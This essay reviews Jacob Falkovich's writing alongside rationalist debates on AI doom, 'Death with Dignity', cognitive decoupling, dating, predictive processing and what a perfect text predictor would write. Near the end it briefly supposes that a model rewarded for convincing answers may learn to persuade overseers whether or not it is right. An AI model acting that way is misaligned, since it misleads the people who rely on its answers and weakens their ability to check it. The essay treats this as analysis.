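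A woman who works in AI replied that he should say he didn't *want* to raise a family, since he had a better than 90% chance of doing so in a fairly normal way if he tried. She added that parents had always raised children for a world unlike their own. When others pressed her, she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, and the chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its arrival at 5%. The product is one in 2,000, while his estimate was above one in two.

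Another reader compared her to someone who tells a medieval Norwegian not to worry about the plague because his parents had worries too, and who turns out not to believe in the plague. This was unfair, because she had said from the start that she thought he was overconfident about the danger. But the comparison shows why such reassurance often fails. Most of her calm came from her forecast, so he could not share her calm without accepting the forecast too.

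### "Death with Dignity"

The mood was probably at its lowest in April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced on April Fools' Day that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but most of the post was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment and that people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival:

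log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that humanity survives. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, though the second change increases p by over 160 times as much. The scale lets people who think the situation is nearly hopeless see their work as progress.

Yudkowsky warned against lying to keep people's spirits up, and against clever schemes that make sense only if you assume they will succeed. He wanted people to keep reasoning from what they believed was true, however sad it was. His advice is harsher than Falkovich's because he doesn't promise that things will turn out normal. Falkovich does not seem to have responded publicly to Yudkowsky's post.

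Many others did. One reader began with an obscenity and wrote that aiming for dignity felt like giving up, whatever the odds. If humanity survived, this reader did not want to look back and find that dignity had been the goal. Another had cried over the post and asked for guidance on mental health. But a few people said it had persuaded them to work on alignment, because they now saw that they couldn't leave it to the experts.

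*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but objected to his slogan because it sounded like a terminally ill patient making peace with death. It took its alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a draw that could still rescue a losing player. A good player who is far behind identifies those draws and plans for one of them. The paper described this as the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but easier to live with. It mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

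Some commenters thought the new slogan was more dangerous. A card player can often count the outs, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who wrongly believed only one was left might try something reckless and ruin other chances they had not noticed. The writer agreed that this was a legitimate concern but thought it a bigger problem that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

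## Detached reasoning and the community's turn to AI

The readers who argued over "Death with Dignity" disagreed about how to live with a conclusion they had reached by abstract reasoning. Falkovich's most direct criticism of rationalists is about the limits of that reasoning. He makes it in the title essay of *Coupling for Decouplers*, which dates from 2025, the first year of his newsletter. The essay opens with the man at Lighthaven whose AI timelines ruled out going on a date. It is mostly about love, but in one passage Falkovich complains that rationalists ignored an important theory of the brain and wrote about AI instead.

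### Thinking without context

The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the term *cognitive decoupling* for the ability to follow formal rules while setting aside context and experience. *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) describes two of his examples. In one, people have to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other. They should turn over the even cards and the cards that aren't red, since nothing on the back of a red card could break the rule. Many people get this wrong, but they do better when the rule is about eating tripe and getting sick, and better still when it is about drinking beer.

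The other example is the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true, so it is easy to miss that the argument is invalid. By the same reasoning, steam engines would be alive, since they need water too. Someone good at decoupling sees the flaw without this counterexample because she ignores what she knows about roses.

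Falkovich quotes the rationalist writer Sarah Constantin, who speculated that there is a "cognitive decoupling elite" of people who are good at probability. She guessed that they are more likely than others to be male, to have studied mathematics, to hold utilitarian views and to call themselves rational. Falkovich uses her guess to describe his readers.

"Decoupling" also describes a way of arguing. According to *A high decoupling failure*, high decouplers isolate an idea from its surroundings, as a scientist isolates a variable, while low decouplers treat a claim as inseparable from the people who usually make it and the stories it supports. *Decoupling contextualising and rationality* (2022) defends both habits. Context can help show how reliable other evidence is. If a drug's maker paid for the trial, a careful reader trusts the result less, even if she can't find a mistake in it.

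Falkovich extends decoupling to include separating judgement from action, and general truths from one's own situation. He connects it to the *outside view*, an idea Kahneman popularised. A couple planning a new kitchen take the *inside view* if they add up the time for each job, and the outside view if they ask how long other people's kitchens took. The second estimate is usually longer and more accurate. In Falkovich's version, the outside view is that of a detached observer who compares a case with similar ones, and the inside view includes a person's own wishes, fears and embarrassment.

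Falkovich thinks detachment works well when a question has the same answer for everyone, there is plenty of data, and personal biases are stopping other clever people from working out the answer. His example is COVID-19, on which he now says rationalists were weeks ahead of the experts and years ahead of journalists. In 2020 he said they were months ahead of both.

This gives the outside view too much credit. In February 2020, the obvious cases to compare with COVID-19 were SARS, swine flu and Ebola, none of which had shut down American life, so the comparison was a reason to stay calm. The reason for alarm was how fast this particular virus was spreading, which is closer to an inside view in Kahneman's sense. Detachment probably did help by making people care less about how their worry looked.

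Choosing the comparison is harder still for AI. An AI catastrophe looks unlikely when compared with past predictions that the world was about to end, which all failed, but much more likely when compared with what happened to other animals once humans became smarter than they were. A detached observer still needs an argument about AI to choose between these comparisons.

### Bob and Alice

Falkovich says that in dating "there's only the inside view." No group of similar couples is narrow enough to show whether two particular people will suit each other. Wanting to be compatible also changes how they behave, which makes them more likely to become so, while fear of being incompatible can make it less likely.

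Falkovich gives the example of a brunch he hosted, where a rationalist friend he calls Bob noticed an attractive woman he calls Alice. Bob did not talk to her, but the next day he texted Falkovich to ask whether she was single. Falkovich then asked Alice if he could give Bob her number, and she said no.

Bob had followed the usual rationalist advice to answer a simple question before making a decision that depends on it. Falkovich thinks Bob chose the wrong question. Anyone who checked whether Alice was single would get the same answer, but whether she would go out with Bob depended on what he did, including how he approached her and whether he paid attention to what she cared about. Even if she had been married, she might have liked him enough to introduce him to her single friends.

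To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Bob thought there was a 50% chance that Alice was single. Talking to her at brunch would give him a 20% chance of a date if she was single and a 2% chance if she wasn't, perhaps because her relationship was ending. Waiting and sending a request through the host would give him a 5% chance if she was single and no chance otherwise.

Talking to her: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

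Asking the host the next day: 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%

Bob should have talked to Alice. But ordinary decision theory gives that answer too, because it compares the likely results of each action without assuming that the chance of success is fixed. Bob could also have asked the host quietly during brunch and then gone over. His mistake was letting the brunch end. Even if he had been charming, we don't know that Alice would have said yes.

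Falkovich expects a version of this objection, that dating is just a hard system to model and rationalists should use whatever methods get them what they want. He replies that people don't know what they want from dating. When he asked his readers, they gave him a mixture of real desires, desires copied from other people, and confusion. Bob had not wanted a date with Alice ten minutes before he saw her, and ten minutes into the date he would have wanted something different. This is a better argument than the story about the text message, because the calculation above assumes that Bob knows how much a date is worth to him. If the relationship will change what he values, it is not obvious whether he should use his present values or his later ones.

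A commenter on LessWrong took Falkovich to be saying that people need more practice and fewer models. The commenter agreed that this was true of some people but thought it was mostly false of relationships, because people with a good model know what to try and need fewer attempts. The commenter had spent years becoming a skilled lover, but this did not make a partner want sex more often. Another ten years of practice would not have helped, the commenter argued, because the partner's feedback was misleading. A different approach, suggested by a series of blog posts, worked within a few tries. The commenter added that knowing what people typically want also makes it easier to discover your own wants.

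Falkovich still sees some use for models. He says he combines mathematical rules that he can teach with virtues that people absorb slowly. To explain why rationalists avoid the subject, he quotes Scott Alexander, who doubted that general reasoning skills would achieve much in areas where people had spent centuries building up *metis*, or practical knowledge from experience. Alexander had used a similar argument against him in 2019, when Falkovich counted meeting his wife among the rewards of rationality. Falkovich now accepts that it applies to dating, though he still thinks rationalism has a lot to contribute if it can "get over itself."

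He also believes that the wish to be impartial draws rationalists to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, with no extra weight given to the person making the choice. Falkovich calls this "a philosophy of nobody in particular" and thinks it is useless for choosing a partner, since nobody wants to be loved as one of many equally good options. The wish to be impartial may explain part of utilitarianism's appeal, but that is not evidence that utilitarianism is false. Concern about AI doesn't depend on utilitarianism either, since a parent who cares only about her own children has a strong reason to worry about something that might kill them.

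### The brain and "AI posting"

Falkovich has a theory about why detachment feels unnatural. Rationalists admire Bayes' rule, which tells a person how to change a belief when new evidence arrives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you hear a noise in the kitchen at night and start with odds of 1 to 4 that it is the cat. Then something falls off the counter, which is eight times as likely if the cat is there as if it isn't. The odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1 in favour of the cat.

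*Predictive processing* is the theory that the brain does something like this all the time. It predicts what the senses will report and, when the prediction is wrong, either adjusts or acts to make the prediction come true. On this account, a person raises an arm because the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm and the muscles then produce it. Falkovich stresses that the brain uses large models of the world with the self at the centre, rather than judging one proposition at a time from a detached viewpoint. He thinks dating suits such a brain better than detached analysis does.

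This supports his advice less than he suggests. If all thinking works by predictive processing, then so does a rationalist's calculation about dating. A theory of how the brain works can't show by itself which kind of thinking Bob should have used.

Falkovich says that he and Alexander wrote excited articles about the theory a few years after LessWrong began, and that almost everyone else called it a cool story and decided to "just do AI posting now." One reader in the *Coupling for Decouplers* discussion disputed this history, saying that nobody had "found" that the brain works this way. In this reader's account, some people found a speculative theory interesting, others asked for a more concrete model and stronger evidence, and the answer was that more research was needed, which left little to discuss. Another person thought the theory was still the best guess of those involved, but that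 the field moved slowly and gave people less to act on than AI did.

That is a reasonable defence of ignoring the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Falkovich is right about the amount of AI posting. The highest-rated LessWrong post of June 2025 was *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by MIRI's Nate Soares, posting as So8res, and at least eight of the next nine were also about AI. Interest in AI had not driven out interest in the brain or in love, though. One of the AI posts was by Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, and a post on the value of romantic relationships came fourteenth.

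### Minds without bodies

Falkovich had also written about AI himself. In 2022, he wrote an essay for the Metaculus Journal called *Action Ontologies, Computer Ontologies*. He followed it with *Artificial Wordcels*, where he used predictive processing to ask how an AI system's understanding of the world might differ from a person's.

He begins with the fact that no neuron comes labelled as a tomato detector, or even as part of vision. The brain has to work out from patterns in its activity that some signals belong together. It also evolved to guide action and keep a body alive, so what it learns depends on hands and blood vessels as well as eyes. A tomato on a table seems real because you can pick it up and eat it, while a picture of one doesn't seem real even if the light reaching your eye is the same. An AI system without a human body might therefore divide up the world differently, even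 if it did a human task such as driving a car.

Falkovich drew the other half of his argument from his newborn daughter. About every three hours, a baby experiences a face, a voice, a smell, warmth and milk all at once, and its hunger goes away. It learns to recognise the person responsible long before it recognises itself. Later, it learns concepts from that person's speech that it could not learn from appearances alone. Falkovich cites an experiment by the psychologist Fei Xu and her students, who showed ten-month-old babies toys that looked nothing alike. When the adults called several toys by the same nonsense word, the babies expected those toys to make the same noise.

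Falkovich says that a parent who says "look, honey, it's a..." gives a baby a shortcut, because the baby knows that the next sound matters more than most of what it has heard that day. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from a huge mass of text without anyone pointing at things. Falkovich thought its writing resembled what people produce on autopilot, with words that fit together but don't mean much. He did not know whether more text would fix this. The next model might need only a little more and take over his blog, or it might need far more than humans had ever written, in which case someone would probably have to build a shortcut for it.

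Falkovich warned readers that he was speculating. When he tried his ideas about AI on friends in the field, one said they were obviously true, another said they were clearly false, and the rest shrugged. He mainly wanted to stop people, including himself, from assuming that other minds must be like human ones.

Yudkowsky had tried to teach the same lesson in the Sequences, but Falkovich reached it by thinking about babies and brains. Although Falkovich does not say so, the lesson matters for AI alignment because a system with different concepts might interpret an instruction such as "keep people safe" in a way that no human would. Such a system would not necessarily be dangerous.

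### The perfect text predictor

*Artificial Wordcels* also contains Falkovich's most technical disagreement about AI. Alexander had imagined GPT-∞, a system exactly like GPT-3 but infinitely good at its job. Someone prompts it with the opening words of a document, which introduce a paper that completely solved the AI alignment problem. Alexander thought a perfect system should then write the real solution.

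Falkovich answered that this was a misunderstanding of GPT's task, which is to give answers that people would judge correct or that match what people have already written. If no human knows how to align AI, he wrote, GPT-∞ wouldn't have the answer either.

A commenter pointed out that this was wrong too. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in text from its training collection. Its penalty for each token was

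−log q

where q is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs. So a perfect predictor would continue Alexander's opening in the way that such texts usually continue. If 990 out of 1,000 documents that begin like this are blog posts by people who have solved nothing, it will produce that sort of blog post 99% of the time. The commenter expected about the same quality as other pages on the internet containing those words.

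The correction weakens both Alexander's argument and Falkovich's. A predictor's writing doesn't necessarily show everything it is able to work out. Yudkowsky later gave the example of a document that lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author could choose the primes and multiply them, but a predictor given the large number first has to factor it, which is much harder. A perfect predictor might therefore be able to work out things that no human has and still write a mediocre blog post when given Alexander's opening. A cleverer opening might produce something better, but the training text would include nothing from a world in which people had solved alignment, so there is no guarantee of what the predictor would write.

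By 2026, AI models had proved theorems that no human had proved. Developers train these models to predict text, but they also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a new mathematical proof without a reference answer, so the model can go beyond what people have written.

This refutes the broad version of Falkovich's claim, that a system which learns from human writing can't discover what humans don't know. It also answers, at least for mathematics, his question about whether such systems could combine ideas in original ways. It does not show that GPT-∞ would have solved alignment, because these models learned from more than text prediction. His guess that developers might have to add something looks fairly good in hindsight, though the reinforcement learning they added is not much like a parent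 naming a flower.

His point about human judges also still matters where no automatic check exists. To solve alignment, someone would have to show how a system will behave once it is more capable than the people testing it. Researchers can test parts of a proposed solution, but no program can confirm all of it the way a program can confirm a proof. If people reward the answers they find convincing, a model may learn to convince them whether or not it is right. The new theorems also provide little evidence about whether AI systems share human concepts, since a proof is valid whatever sort of mind produced it.

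### What rationalists owe the AI question

In his remark about AI posting, Falkovich complains that too little attention went to an idea that could have changed how rationalists understood themselves. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, made almost the opposite complaint in September 2025, saying that the community did too little to rally behind warnings about AI.

Both could be right, since people can read about AI every day without supporting anyone who is trying to stop a catastrophe. In the June 2025 ratings, a post by So8res about speaking up came first with 531 points, and a post announcing endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, came second with 488. But readers also approved of criticism of the case for alarm, giving 376 points to a long attack on the timeline models in *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and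 212 to a post suggesting that people consider chilling out in 2028. Voting on a website takes little effort and carries little risk, so these votes are weak evidence of what anyone would do in public.

A community that rewards people for finding mistakes will have trouble rallying. Shapira wants members to stand behind a warning if they agree with its main point, but rationalists have learned to speak up when they think a colleague's timeline is badly wrong. Falkovich values that habit highly. If members kept quiet about weak arguments for the sake of the cause, outsiders would have less reason to trust the warnings. But if members always argue about details, outsiders may think the community disagrees about the danger itself.

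Falkovich does not seem to have said whether rationalists have a duty to work on AI risk or to support those who do. In the introduction to *Coupling for Decouplers*, he lists AI among the rationalist interests that dating touches on. He objects to the neglect of dating but does not say that anyone should stop writing about AI.

Falkovich advised Bob to act before having all the answers, which could be useful advice for Shapira. Falkovich gave it for questions whose answers depend on the person asking. Whether a particular AI system is dangerous doesn't depend on who asks, but whether a company builds it may depend partly on how many people object and how clearly they say so.
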